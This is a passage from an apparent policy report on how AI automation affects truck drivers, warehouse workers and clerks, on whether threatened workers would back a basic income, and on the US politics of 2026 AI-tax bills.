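Data entry is the easiest of these jobs to automate because it is close to a single task. Software can read a scanned form, copy the fields into a database and flag the ones it can't read, leaving people to deal with bad handwriting and contradictory entries. Data entry workers are also by far the smallest group, so even if all their jobs disappeared, the national total would barely change.

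In bookkeeping, AI agents can sort transactions, match invoices to payments and draft the monthly accounts. A person still has to find out why a supplier billed twice, and a business owner wants somebody to be responsible when the tax return is wrong. One bookkeeper may handle the accounts of many more small firms, which would reduce the number of jobs unless cheaper bookkeeping brings in enough new customers.

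AI customer service agents can look up an order, explain a policy and issue a refund, and employers use similar tools for their own staff. One large company built a system that answers employees' questions from its handbook and benefits records, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The system took over this task without eliminating anyone's job, and the company's human resources staff now spend more time on long conversations about careers.

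The gain from giving customer-support workers an AI assistant is easier to measure. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 of these workers at a company that gradually introduced an assistant. Those with access to it resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. With the same number of problems to solve, such a company would need 13 per cent fewer people. The least experienced workers improved most. An employer could respond by hiring more beginners, since they become useful sooner, or fewer, since the experienced staff can handle the work.

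Job losses among general office clerks are harder to estimate because AI agents can do only part of the job. They can draft letters, keep calendars and update files, but they can't sign for a parcel or deal with an angry visitor at the front desk. An office with one clerk may automate half the work and still need the clerk.

The official projections imply few layoffs. Customer service is expected to lose about 15,000 jobs a year, while around 340,000 positions a year fall vacant because people leave. Nationally, employers would have to cut roughly one job in eight every year before the cuts exceeded the number of people leaving. As with truck drivers, there can still be layoffs in some places even when national departures exceed the cuts. The bureau also assumes that employers will adopt new technology at about the same pace as in the past, so its projections would miss a sudden change.

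### What has happened to employment in exposed jobs

The clearest sign of an effect so far is among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records up to mid-2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. They compared the occupations most and least exposed to AI within the same companies. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, which include customer service and software development, fell 13 per cent relative to the least exposed after late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them.

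Employment can show a relative fall of 13 per cent without companies dismissing 13 per cent of their young staff. If employment in the least exposed jobs had risen from 100 to 110, the same result would put the most exposed jobs, also starting at 100, at about 96. Most of that gap would be due to companies hiring fewer people, not to dismissals.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) searched the job advertisements of about 285,000 American companies for jobs created to bring generative AI into the business, and treated companies with such jobs as adopters. Within a year and a half, junior employment at the adopters fell roughly 8 per cent below that of other companies, mostly because the adopters hired fewer juniors. The weakness of this method is that companies that advertise for AI specialists differ from the rest in many ways, and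 may have been planning smaller teams anyway.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including office clerks and customer support, up to the end of 2024. It ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The study surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. It compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

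These findings can all be true. A company can stop recruiting 22-year-olds without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, who made up most of the Danish sample. Denmark also has different employment rules, and the chatbots of 2024 could do much less by themselves than the agents of 2026.

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study by economists at the AI company Anthropic, measured exposure by what people use the company's models for at work. Customer service representatives and data entry keyers ranked near the top. The study compared workers in the most exposed occupations with those whose jobs showed no such use, and found no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022. Workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than before, but this result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an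 interest in the question, but the pattern matches that in the payroll study, which used data from another source.

Economists disagree about how much of the young workers' trouble comes from AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and advertisements for software jobs began to fall months before ChatGPT appeared that November. Comparing workers inside the same company partly answers this objection, because higher interest rates affect the whole company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also got similar results after leaving out technology firms. But a company under pressure usually stops hiring beginners first, and it may do so most in the office jobs that are exposed to AI. A stronger test would be to track clerical hiring once interest rates and pandemic overstaffing no longer affect it, and check whether the gap keeps growing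 as AI agents improve.

So far the damage appears mostly as a harder start for young people, who have no lost wage for a targeted scheme to replace.

### The layoffs that employers blame on AI

News reports often rely on a simpler number, the monthly count of job cuts announced by American employers. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the count and sorts the cuts by the reason the employer gives. AI has been one of the reasons since 2023. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 cuts in November 2026, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In the first 11 months of the year, they blamed it for 142,393 cuts, or 21 per cent of all those announced.

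Challenger, Gray & Christmas has to make judgements when it sorts job cuts by cause, and its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) gives two examples. Visa said it was cutting 7 per cent of its staff in an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, and Challenger counted those cuts under AI. A Bronx hospital system eliminated 12 nursing positions after it bought new software. The nurses' union blamed AI, but the hospital called that description misleading. Challenger counted those 12 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which is not part of the AI total.

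The count can be too high because nobody checks the employer's explanation. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, says that naming AI in a layoff announcement can win over investors. A company with falling sales has good reason to describe its cuts as modernisation. The firm also counts all the cuts in a multi-year plan on the day the plan is announced. Procter & Gamble, for instance, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030 and gave AI as one of the reasons. Some of those jobs may end when workers retire, and others may never be cut.

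Challenger's count of job cuts caused by AI can also be too low. Naming AI may put off employees and job applicants, so some companies call the same cuts restructuring, and Challenger expects companies to become more careful about naming AI as governments start to regulate it. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) lists 54,836 cuts in the AI category for 2025. Adding the 20,219 cuts in the "possibly AI" category would have raised that total by 37 per cent. Small employers can also cut staff without any recorded announcement. CME Group notes that the count draws on state data about mass layoffs, which by design leave out most small layoffs.

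The count's largest omission is jobs that disappear without a layoff. It would include neither Amazon's 160,000 avoided hires nor 1,200 departures from Stone Mountain. The *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists only 21,355 cuts announced by warehouse companies in the first 11 months of 2026, 77 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Even when warehouse robots did cause layoffs, those layoffs would often fall outside the AI total because the firm has a separate category for automation.

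Clerks probably account for a minority of the cuts blamed on AI. Challenger said in July that such cuts had been limited outside the technology industry. That began to change in November, when insurers, which employ many clerks, announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, a monthly record for the industry. Allstate was among the companies that cited AI. One month is too little to establish a trend, particularly when the total was sixteen times October's.

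Job cuts blamed on AI in 2026 average about 13,000 a month, a small number compared with the roughly 1.7 million people American employers lay off or discharge in an ordinary month. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers shed 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent. Slow automation through attrition would produce this mix of weak hiring and low unemployment, but so would a shrinking labour force or cautious employers.

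### The three occupations compared

The most employers could save in wages, if machines did all the work at no cost, is the wage bill, which is the number of workers multiplied by their pay. The wage bill for truck drivers, warehouse workers and clerks totals about $570 billion a year. That is less than a quarter of the $2.5 trillion gross cost of Stern's basic income, so even a tax that took all the savings could not pay for it.

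The warehouse row covers people who move freight and stock by hand, including some who work outside warehouses. It excludes shelf stockers and order fillers, most of whom work in shops. The clerical row combines the four groups above and uses median pay, which slightly understates the wage bill.

| | Workers | Typical pay | Wage bill | Pace of automation | Form of job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
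| Heavy-truck drivers | 2.06 million | $59,710 | $123 billion | Slow until factories can build thousands of driverless trucks a year | Unfilled vacancies at long-haul carriers, then layoffs as fewer drivers are left to retire or quit |
| Warehouse workers who move goods by hand | About 3 million | $42,260 | $127 billion | Steady, one building at a time; robots move goods, while people do most storing, picking and loading | Jobs never created, attrition, and more temporary work |
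| Clerks | About 7.2 million | About $45,000 | $320 billion | Potentially fast, because software needs no new buildings or vehicles | Fewer openings for beginners, with some announced layoffs |

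## Predicting whether threatened workers will want a basic income

The automation scenario assumes that workers who expect a machine to take their job will want the government to tax those who gain from automation and pay everyone a basic income. This combines three claims: that people at risk want more redistribution, that they want a basic income in particular, and that the threat of automation causes both preferences. Surveys support the claim about redistribution fairly well. The evidence for the claim about basic income is much weaker, because threatened workers lean more towards policies that protect jobs. Experiments show that news about automation can change people's opinions, but usually only a little.

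### Routine work and the wish for redistribution

The best-known evidence on redistribution comes from *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2017). The paper uses European Social Survey answers from 64,639 people in 17 countries, collected between 2002 and 2012. Each occupation has a score for how much of its work is routine, meaning that a computer could do it by following step-by-step rules. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income.

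People in more routine jobs supported redistribution more than people of the same income, education, age and sex in less routine jobs, but the difference was small. One standard deviation more routine work, roughly the step from a building worker to a machine operator, added 0.05 points to an average agreement score of 3.66. Belonging to a trade union added about 0.18 points. Thewissen and Rueda also ran a simpler analysis that counted only whether people agreed. Based on those results, office clerks, who have the most routine jobs, would be about 7 percentage points more likely to favour redistribution than otherwise similar drivers.

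Workers in routine jobs seem to want redistribution as a form of insurance. The link between routine work and support for redistribution was more than twice as strong among people with 175 per cent of their country's average income as among people with half the average. Well-paid workers usually oppose redistribution, but those in routine jobs have more to lose if a machine replaces them.

The study is a poor guide for truck drivers. It ranks their job as the second least routine of the 21 groups, after general managers, because its scores are based on an American dictionary of occupations from the late 1970s, when nobody expected a computer to drive a lorry. Thewissen and Rueda found the same pattern when they used the Oxford estimates behind the claim that 47 per cent of jobs are at risk, but the main result still applies more naturally to clerks than to drivers.

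It also can't prove that risk causes the opinion, since people choose their occupations. Thewissen and Rueda argue that this choice should hide part of the effect, because cautious people, who like public insurance, would avoid risky jobs. That holds only if people can tell which jobs are risky when they choose them, and few clerks hired in the 1990s could have.

### Why the wish doesn't carry over to a basic income

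Dermont and Weisstanner (2020), in *Automation and the future of the welfare state*, repeated the analysis with the same occupation scores and a newer round of the survey, from 2016 and 2017, in 21 countries. The link between routine work and support for redistribution was almost identical. They found no link between routine work and support for a basic income, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

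The people who liked the idea of a basic income were young, highly educated or unemployed. Older people and those with less education, who are more likely to favour redistribution, were more sceptical.

The survey's wording may explain part of this. Respondents read that the payment would cover essential living costs, be funded by taxes and replace many other social benefits. A bookkeeping clerk who has paid into unemployment insurance for 20 years could reasonably see that replacement as a loss. The survey also gave no amount, so some respondents may have imagined a comfortable income and others a bare minimum.

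Opinions were also weak. About 7 per cent of respondents said they didn't know, and most of the others avoided the "strongly" options. This was true even in Switzerland, where interviews began three months after the national referendum on a basic income.

Newer evidence comes from asking people about their fear directly instead of inferring it from their job titles. In its 2024 Risks that Matter survey, the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely it was that an AI tool would take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. About 35 per cent thought it likely, and the share varied little with education. The figures below compare people who thought it likely with those who thought it unlikely, after adjusting for age, sex, education, income and type of job contract.

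| Response to technological change | Support among people who fear replacement | Support among people who don't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation tax (robot tax) | about 60% | about 47% | +13 points |
| Basic income | about 55% | about 50% | +5 points |
| Higher unemployment benefits | about half | about half | slightly positive |
| Adult retraining | about 53% | over 60% | at least −7 points |

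In the OECD survey, unlike in the earlier European data, workers who fear losing their jobs to technology are more likely to support a basic income. The OECD ran its survey after the release of ChatGPT and presented each policy as a response to new technology, and either could explain the difference. But fear is much more strongly linked to support for the automation tax, which would make it more expensive to replace a worker. Support for retraining is higher among people who feel safe than among threatened workers, who would have to retrain.

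By these numbers, a basic income would gain little support if fear alone spread. Suppose the share of workers who fear replacement doubles from 35 to 70 per cent, and this fear fully explains the gaps in the table. Support for a basic income, already about half in these countries, would then rise by less than 2 percentage points (0.35 × 5), and support for an automation tax by about 4.5 (0.35 × 13).

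Respondents who thought many people receive benefits they don't deserve were more likely to support automation taxes and retraining, and less likely to support a basic income. People who feared replacement were less eager for a basic income in countries with high social spending than in countries with low spending, but their support for an automation tax was high everywhere. Threatened workers may therefore be easier to win over to a basic income in a country with low benefits than in Denmark.

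### What happens when researchers change the threat

Workers who fear automation may differ in many other ways from those who don't. Someone who finds new software hard to learn may be more afraid of losing a job and also more in favour of generous benefits, without the fear causing the opinion. An information experiment deals with this problem by giving randomly chosen respondents a fact that changes how threatened they feel, then comparing their later answers with everyone else's.

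*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in the spring of 2022. Respondents first estimated the chance that automation would cost them their job within ten years. The average answer was 35 per cent, and nearly 50 per cent among people who transport and move goods. Half of the sample then saw the average estimate for their own occupation next to their own guess. That average came from an earlier survey of workers. Some respondents read that it came from a study by Oxford economists, but this made little difference.

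Seeing a figure of 40 per cent was bad news for a worker who had guessed 10 per cent and good news for one who had guessed 70. If the threat shapes opinions, these two workers' opinions should move in different directions compared with those of similar workers who saw no figure.

Learning their automation risk changed workers' opinions mainly when it was higher than they had guessed. Golin and Rauh found the clearest effect when they asked how much everyone should receive if a basic income replaced all other transfer programmes. Workers shown a risk at least 50 percentage points above their own guess raised the amount by 77 log points and wanted an average income tax rate about 4 percentage points higher.

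A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm of an amount. A rise of 77 log points multiplies the amount by e^0.77, or about 2.16, so $1,000 a month would become about $2,160. Milder bad news raised the amount by 24 log points, or about 27 per cent.

But this doesn't mean the typical worker wanted twice as much. Since zero has no logarithm, Golin and Rauh added one dollar to every answer. A move from $0 to $1,000 then counts as a rise of about 691 log points. If 11 workers in every 100 made that move and the other 89 didn't change their answers, the average would go up by 76 log points. The result could therefore come from a few people dropping their opposition to any payment, from many people asking for more, or from both.

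The question also offered no alternatives to a basic income, so a worker could ask for a larger one and still prefer a job guarantee or a ban on the machine. When Golin and Rauh asked about other responses, workers who received very bad news were 9 percentage points more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

A comparison within the same study shows that ordinary surveys can overstate how much fear of automation raises the tax rate workers want. Among workers who received no information, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax of less than 15 per cent, while those certain of losing their job wanted about a third, a gap of at least 18 points. In the experiment, news that was worse by the full 100 points raised the preferred rate by only 1.9 points on average. Many respondents probably didn't fully believe the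 number they saw, so the true effect of fear may be larger. Still, most of the gap probably reflects other differences between fearful and confident workers.

General messages about automation have had less effect. Menon and Zhang tested 2,440 adults and found that their policy views barely changed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which covered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the autumn of 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who welcomed AI and automation, warned about them, or did some of both, while the rest read nothing.

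Among respondents who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Reading the warning raised this share by 6.7 percentage points, but it raised support for any particular remedy much less. Support for a group of redistributive policies, which included a basic income, a minimum wage and higher unemployment benefits, rose slightly after all three statements, even the optimistic one, so that rise can't be a response to the threat.

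Battiston and colleagues then offered everyone a choice of real petitions on Change.org. About 43 per cent said they would sign one, and about 3 per cent actually did. The warning didn't make people more willing to sign, while the optimistic and balanced statements made them slightly less willing. The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later and found that the statements no longer had any measurable effect on policy views.

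### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that people who read a forecast about the whole country can assume that the jobs lost will be someone else's. Battiston and colleagues' statements made readers worry about jobs in general but did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to lose their own. Golin and Rauh instead gave each worker a number for their own occupation. They also cite an experiment by Ladreit (2022), in which information about the whole economy changed participants' view of the overall risk but did not change their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy preferences.

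In an experiment by Anelli and others (2025), which Battiston and colleagues describe, workers watched a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected their support for AI regulation and an automation tax, but not for traditional redistribution. A personal threat like this seems to have more effect than a general one, but workers may respond by wanting to restrain automation rather than share its profits.

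The studies also measure different outcomes. Golin and Rauh's strongest result is about the size of a payment, while Battiston and colleagues let respondents choose as many as they liked of nine policies. Someone who already favours a basic income can show stronger support in the first study by asking for a larger payment, but has no way to do so in the second. The experiments also took place in 2022 and 2024, when most workers had never seen an AI agent do a whole task by itself. A clerk who has watched one close the monthly accounts might react more strongly today.

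None of the experiments made anyone lose a job, and losing one may affect support for a basic income more than any warning does. In Dermont and Weisstanner's data, unemployed people were much more likely to favour a basic income, but people in routine jobs were not. The unemployed people in that survey were out of work for many reasons, so this isn't direct evidence about automation, but it suggests that support will grow after people lose jobs rather than when losses are forecast. If companies shrink by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Amazon plans to in Stone Mountain, most of the workers who keep their jobs will never experience the job loss that seems to increase support.

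The people who fail to get hired will mostly be young, and young people in the European data already lean towards a basic income. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 7 in 10 Americans expect AI to reduce jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. If automation does lead people to demand a basic income, job applicants in their twenties may do so before drivers in their fifties.

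### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of adults in June expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, who thought AI would grow the economy but not create jobs. Together, those two beliefs are close to the assumptions of the automation scenario.

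But voters can expect job losses without making them a priority. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 5 per cent of voters mentioned threats to jobs when they described AI in their own words. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck of survey results from March 2026, ranks AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other in a year. In the same deck, 56 per cent worried that they or a family member would lose a job to AI within a year, and 52 per cent worried about losing a job for any reason when the question didn't mention AI. Much of the fear people attach to AI may be ordinary worry about work.

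Support for a basic income or similar payments ranges from 17 to 62 per cent in these polls. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet whose article calls some of the proposed policies troubling, reports that 62 per cent of voters in a Heartland/Rasmussen survey backed a tax on technology companies to pay every American a basic income. In July, Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found 59 per cent support for funding a basic income for every American with a tax on AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a survey of 1,000 adults in June, 39.9 per cent picked a tax-funded "AI dividend" for all Americans from a list of seven ideas. In the Blue Rose deck, 17 per cent wanted the government to give priority to direct income support.

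Most of that range comes from how the pollsters asked.

| Poll | What respondents had to do | Payment to people | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland/Rasmussen | Judge one policy by itself | 62% support | none offered |
| Data for Progress | Judge each of several uses for an AI tax | 59% support | 74% for creating jobs |
| Verasight | Tick any of seven ideas | 39.9% tick it | 37.3% for free retraining |
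| Blue Rose Research | Choose one priority | 17% choose it | 54% for creating good-paying jobs |

A voter who likes two policies can support both in the Data for Progress poll but has to choose between them in the Blue Rose poll. If 74 per cent support creating jobs and 59 per cent support a basic income, at least 33 per cent must support both (74 + 59 − 100). More than half of the people who support a basic income therefore also support creating jobs, and many of them may prefer job creation.

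Naming the source of the money also raises support. Blue Rose found that 49 per cent of Americans would fund a programme to protect workers with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27 per cent with a tax on fortunes above $50 million. When a question pairs a basic income with a popular tax, the answers partly reflect support for the tax. As reported, none of the four questions specifies the size of the payment or whether ordinary workers would have to help pay for it.

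How the policies are named and described also affects the answer. Verasight's "dividend" suggests a share of something people already own. Blue Rose described income support as money from the government for basic needs and compared it with "good-paying jobs", which is the more attractive offer. A fairer test would promise the same income under both policies. The Verasight dividend led retraining by less than 3 points, too little to be sure of in a sample of that size.

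Blue Rose also asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which machines do almost all paid work, where the case for a basic income ought to be easiest to make. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they still preferred a guaranteed job. Trump voters, swing voters and non-voters chose the job. People who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned more towards a basic income, and the middle-aged were more evenly divided. Ramamurti attributes the result to the dignity and purpose people find in work.

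CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey in which 66.8 per cent said that their job makes a meaningful contribution to the world, but only 26.6 per cent thought it was a good job by their own standards. People can want to work without wanting to keep their current job. A long-haul driver who sleeps in the cab, for example, may prefer a guaranteed job to a payment and still be glad to stop driving.

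*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on a survey that Blue Rose ran for CSAIP, an American group that develops policies for sharing the gains from AI. Respondents were given short arguments for and against each of 79 economic policies. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than income support, but 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents after the arguments. When voters approve of so many policies, majority approval for a basic income is weak evidence that they would choose it over other policies.

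These polls have a political purpose. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises the Blue Rose deck as a Democratic messaging document and points out that its last slide is about which messages win support for Democrats. This is a reason to distrust the deck's slogans about a rigged economy, but it doesn't explain why Trump voters preferred jobs to income support by 51 to 13 per cent, and Harris voters by 57 to 21. A more serious weakness is that the same firm carried out three of the surveys that found a preference for work over payments. Data for Progress independently found the same preference, but by a much smaller margin.

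Most of these polls cover the whole public, not the workers at risk. The closest to the scenario is a survey of working-class Americans for the campaign group Working Families Power. The New Republic reports that respondents feared for their jobs and wanted a massive retraining programme, paid for partly by a tax on large corporations that replace workers with AI. This is consistent with the OECD data, in which threatened workers were less keen on retraining than other people, but 53 per cent still supported it.

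Santens, a supporter of basic income, reasonably replied to Data for Progress that a basic income was the only policy on its list that would also help people who keep their jobs but earn less. A voter who thinks only of laid-off workers will prefer a job programme. If automation mostly lowers pay and reduces openings, more voters may decide that a job programme would not help them.

### Whether the anger goes to populists instead

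Threatened workers may also direct their anger at immigrants, imports or politicians instead of asking for a basic income. In their review of earlier research, Golin and Rauh report that populist parties tend to win more of the vote where there is more automation, citing work on Western Europe, Sweden's radical right and the 2016 American presidential election. Using survey data, Im and others (2019) also found that people who feared automation were more likely to vote for the radical right.

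One explanation is that workers blame the wrong cause. A driver can see an immigrant colleague or an imported product more easily than a change in a carrier's software. Golin and Rauh cite Wu (2022), who found signs that workers blame immigrants and foreign workers for jobs lost to machines, and Chaudoin and Mangini (2022), who suggest that opportunistic politicians encourage this. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which promises to protect workers won candidates less support when the threat was automation than when it was offshoring, so a politician seeking votes would do better to talk about foreign competition.

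Most of the evidence for this link comes from correlations across regions. Regions that installed many robots often had a lot of manufacturing, so they also faced import competition and factory closures. Guiso and others (2022), whom Golin and Rauh also cite, argue that financial crises did more than automation to increase populism, because automation creates winners as well as losers.

Golin and Rauh's experiment gives the populist explanation little support. Fearful workers were more likely to call themselves anti-elite and to say they had had enough of experts. But telling workers that their job was at greater risk did not significantly change their scores on an index of populist attitudes. Those who got very bad news placed themselves slightly further to the left. The clearest change in voting plans was a rise in the share of workers who didn't intend to vote, by about 5 percentage points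 when the news was worse by 100 percentage points. A plan that depends on angry voters won't benefit from workers who want redistribution but don't vote.

Losing a job may also affect support for a basic income differently from fearing its loss. Dermont and Weisstanner note that research on the radical right has concentrated on people who fear decline, while studies have found that losing a job moves voters to the left. If so, slow automation through attrition would be the worst case for support, because it would leave many workers anxious about their occupation but still employed, and the unemployed are the most likely to want the payment.

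Demand for redistribution and opposition to immigration are hard to satisfy in one programme. Studies cited by Dermont and Weisstanner find that people with anti-immigrant views are less likely to support a basic income, presumably because a payment to everyone includes immigrants. Stern's version, which would pay only citizens, might meet part of that objection. Automation probably adds somewhat to populist voting in parts of Europe, but nobody has shown that it does this instead of increasing demand for redistribution, and the same worker can want both higher benefits and fewer immigrants.

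### Evidence that would show a real shift

The most useful study would follow the same drivers, warehouse workers and clerks for several years and ask them the same questions before and after their employer stops hiring or cuts jobs. Another poll in which 60 per cent approve of a basic income would add almost nothing, since several already exist. If automation creates demand for a basic income, support should rise more among these workers than among similar workers whose employers haven't automated. The increase should also last for months, unlike the effects that Battiston and colleagues measured. The study would also need to include applicants who can't find a first job, because a sample drawn from payrolls would leave them out.

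The survey question should state the monthly amount, who would pay the tax, and which benefits would end. It should then offer a guaranteed job, retraining and a limit on automation as alternatives at the same public cost. If the share choosing the payment then rose from around 17 per cent to 40 per cent, a drafter could reasonably treat it as a change in what people want. A rise in approval for every policy would only show that people are more worried.

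Workers' bargaining demands may be better evidence of what they want than their answers to polls, because in bargaining they have to give up one thing to get another. In the contracts that require a person in the cab, the Teamsters bargained to keep drivers' jobs. If drivers' unions began to trade that requirement for a share of the savings or for a national payment, that would be strong evidence that threatened workers had come to prefer the money.

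## Judging whether public support would become law

Voters can favour a policy for years without getting it. A popular bill is more likely to pass when its supporters care enough to change their vote over it, when the people who would lose are badly organised or short of money, and when few bodies can block it. A tax on AI companies to fund a basic income does poorly on all three in the United States, where voters rank AI low among their concerns, the companies that would pay are rich and few enough to organise easily, and many bodies can block a bill.

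Suppose a tax takes $100 billion a year from five companies and divides it among 270 million adults. Each adult gets about $370, too little for most people to campaign for. Each company loses $20 billion, so it could spend $1 billion on stopping the tax and, if it succeeded, still save $19 billion in the first year.

Committees in either chamber of Congress can also stop the bill by ignoring it, most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, and the president can veto it. A procedure called budget reconciliation lets some tax and spending bills pass the Senate with a simple majority, but the president can still veto them.

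### What happened to earlier payments

| Payment | Offer | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's Family Assistance Plan, 1969–72 | $1,600 a year for a family of four with no other income | House 243–155 in favour; Senate Finance Committee 10–6 against | Never became law |
| Swiss basic income, 2016 | No amount in the text; campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month per adult | 77% to 23% against | Rejected |
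| US monthly child payments, 2021 | Up to $300 a month per child | Senate 50–49 to create them; House 220–213 to extend them | Lapsed after six months |
| Alaska's dividend | A yearly payment to each resident from oil wealth | In 1999, 83% opposed using the fund's earnings for government spending | Paid every year since 1982, but in smaller amounts |

Nixon's plan came closest to a national guaranteed income, though it covered only families with children and required many of the parents to accept work or training. In the Senate Finance Committee, conservatives who found it too generous joined liberals who found it too small in voting against it. The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, wanted $5,500 for a family of four and campaigned against the plan. The House passed a revised version in 1971 by 288 to 132, but the Senate blocked that too. Congress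 enacted only a guaranteed income for people who were old, blind or disabled. Supporters of an AI-funded payment could split in the same way, between those who would accept $1,000 a year and those who want $1,000 a month.

Swiss citizens who collect 100,000 signatures can put a constitutional amendment to a national vote, so no committee could stop the basic income proposal. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, recalls that the campaign used a giant poster in Geneva to ask people what they would do if their income were taken care of. The amendment left both the amount and the taxes to parliament, so opponents could make their own claims about the cost. The government advised voters to reject it.

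The American child payments ended because one senator opposed extending them. In March 2021 Democrats used reconciliation to raise an existing tax credit for a single year and to send half of it to parents monthly. The payments reached the families of about 61 million children. President Biden's Build Back Better bill, which the House passed that November, would have extended them. The Senate was split 50–50, so Democrats needed all their own votes, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused, citing the cost and inflation. He had also wanted parents to work to qualify. The last payment went out in December. In 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 for a smaller increase in the credit, as part of a package with business tax cuts. The package got 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

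Alaska's dividend has lasted because almost every resident receives it and nobody had to pay a new tax for it. But the same money also funds schools and roads, and voters have been much less successful at protecting the dividend's size. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the dividend, leaving $1,022 per person. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could set the amount, regardless of the formula in the dividend law. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, yet the 2025 payment was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth about 30 per cent as much after inflation.

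### What the proposals of 2026 would pay for

Most of the bills that would tax AI companies would spend the money on jobs, training or unemployment benefits. The bill closest to the automation scenario's tax is described in a Fortune report, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It was proposed by Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and would impose a "token tax" on large AI companies for the use of AI models. Each company would pay 2 per cent of the value of the tokens it sells or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5 per cent.

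The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, modelled on the public works of the 1930s. The agency would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to build housing, modernise infrastructure and provide child and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). At the starting rate, $100 billion of AI revenue would raise about $3 billion, enough to fund 60,000 jobs costing $50,000 each.

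Senator Bernie Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, comes nearer to a basic income. It would create a public wealth fund, a state-owned pool of shares whose returns can go to citizens. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock that leaves the Treasury holding half of each company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expected a first dividend of about $1,000 per person a year, with other money for housing, education and health care. The fund could not sell its shares, so the payment would depend on company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit.

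Senator Mark Kelly would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms. His AI Horizon Fund would pay for training and small-business programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 per cent of lost wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). A driver earning $59,710 would receive about $22,400 over that period, almost four times as much as from a basic income of $1,000 a month.

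U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would raise money from AI infrastructure, rather than tax AI use, for a temporary fund to help workers change jobs. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz was preparing a tax on AI revenue to pay for retraining with a living stipend.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made an "AI Dividend" part of his campaign for Congress. It would pay people directly, but only after AI had done measurable harm. In his article *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores proposes funding it with a token tax, changes to the tax treatment of AI investment, and warrants in the leading AI firms, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The warrants would be worth a lot only if the companies became extremely successful. Some of the revenue would go to training and AI oversight.

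| Proposal | Main use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|
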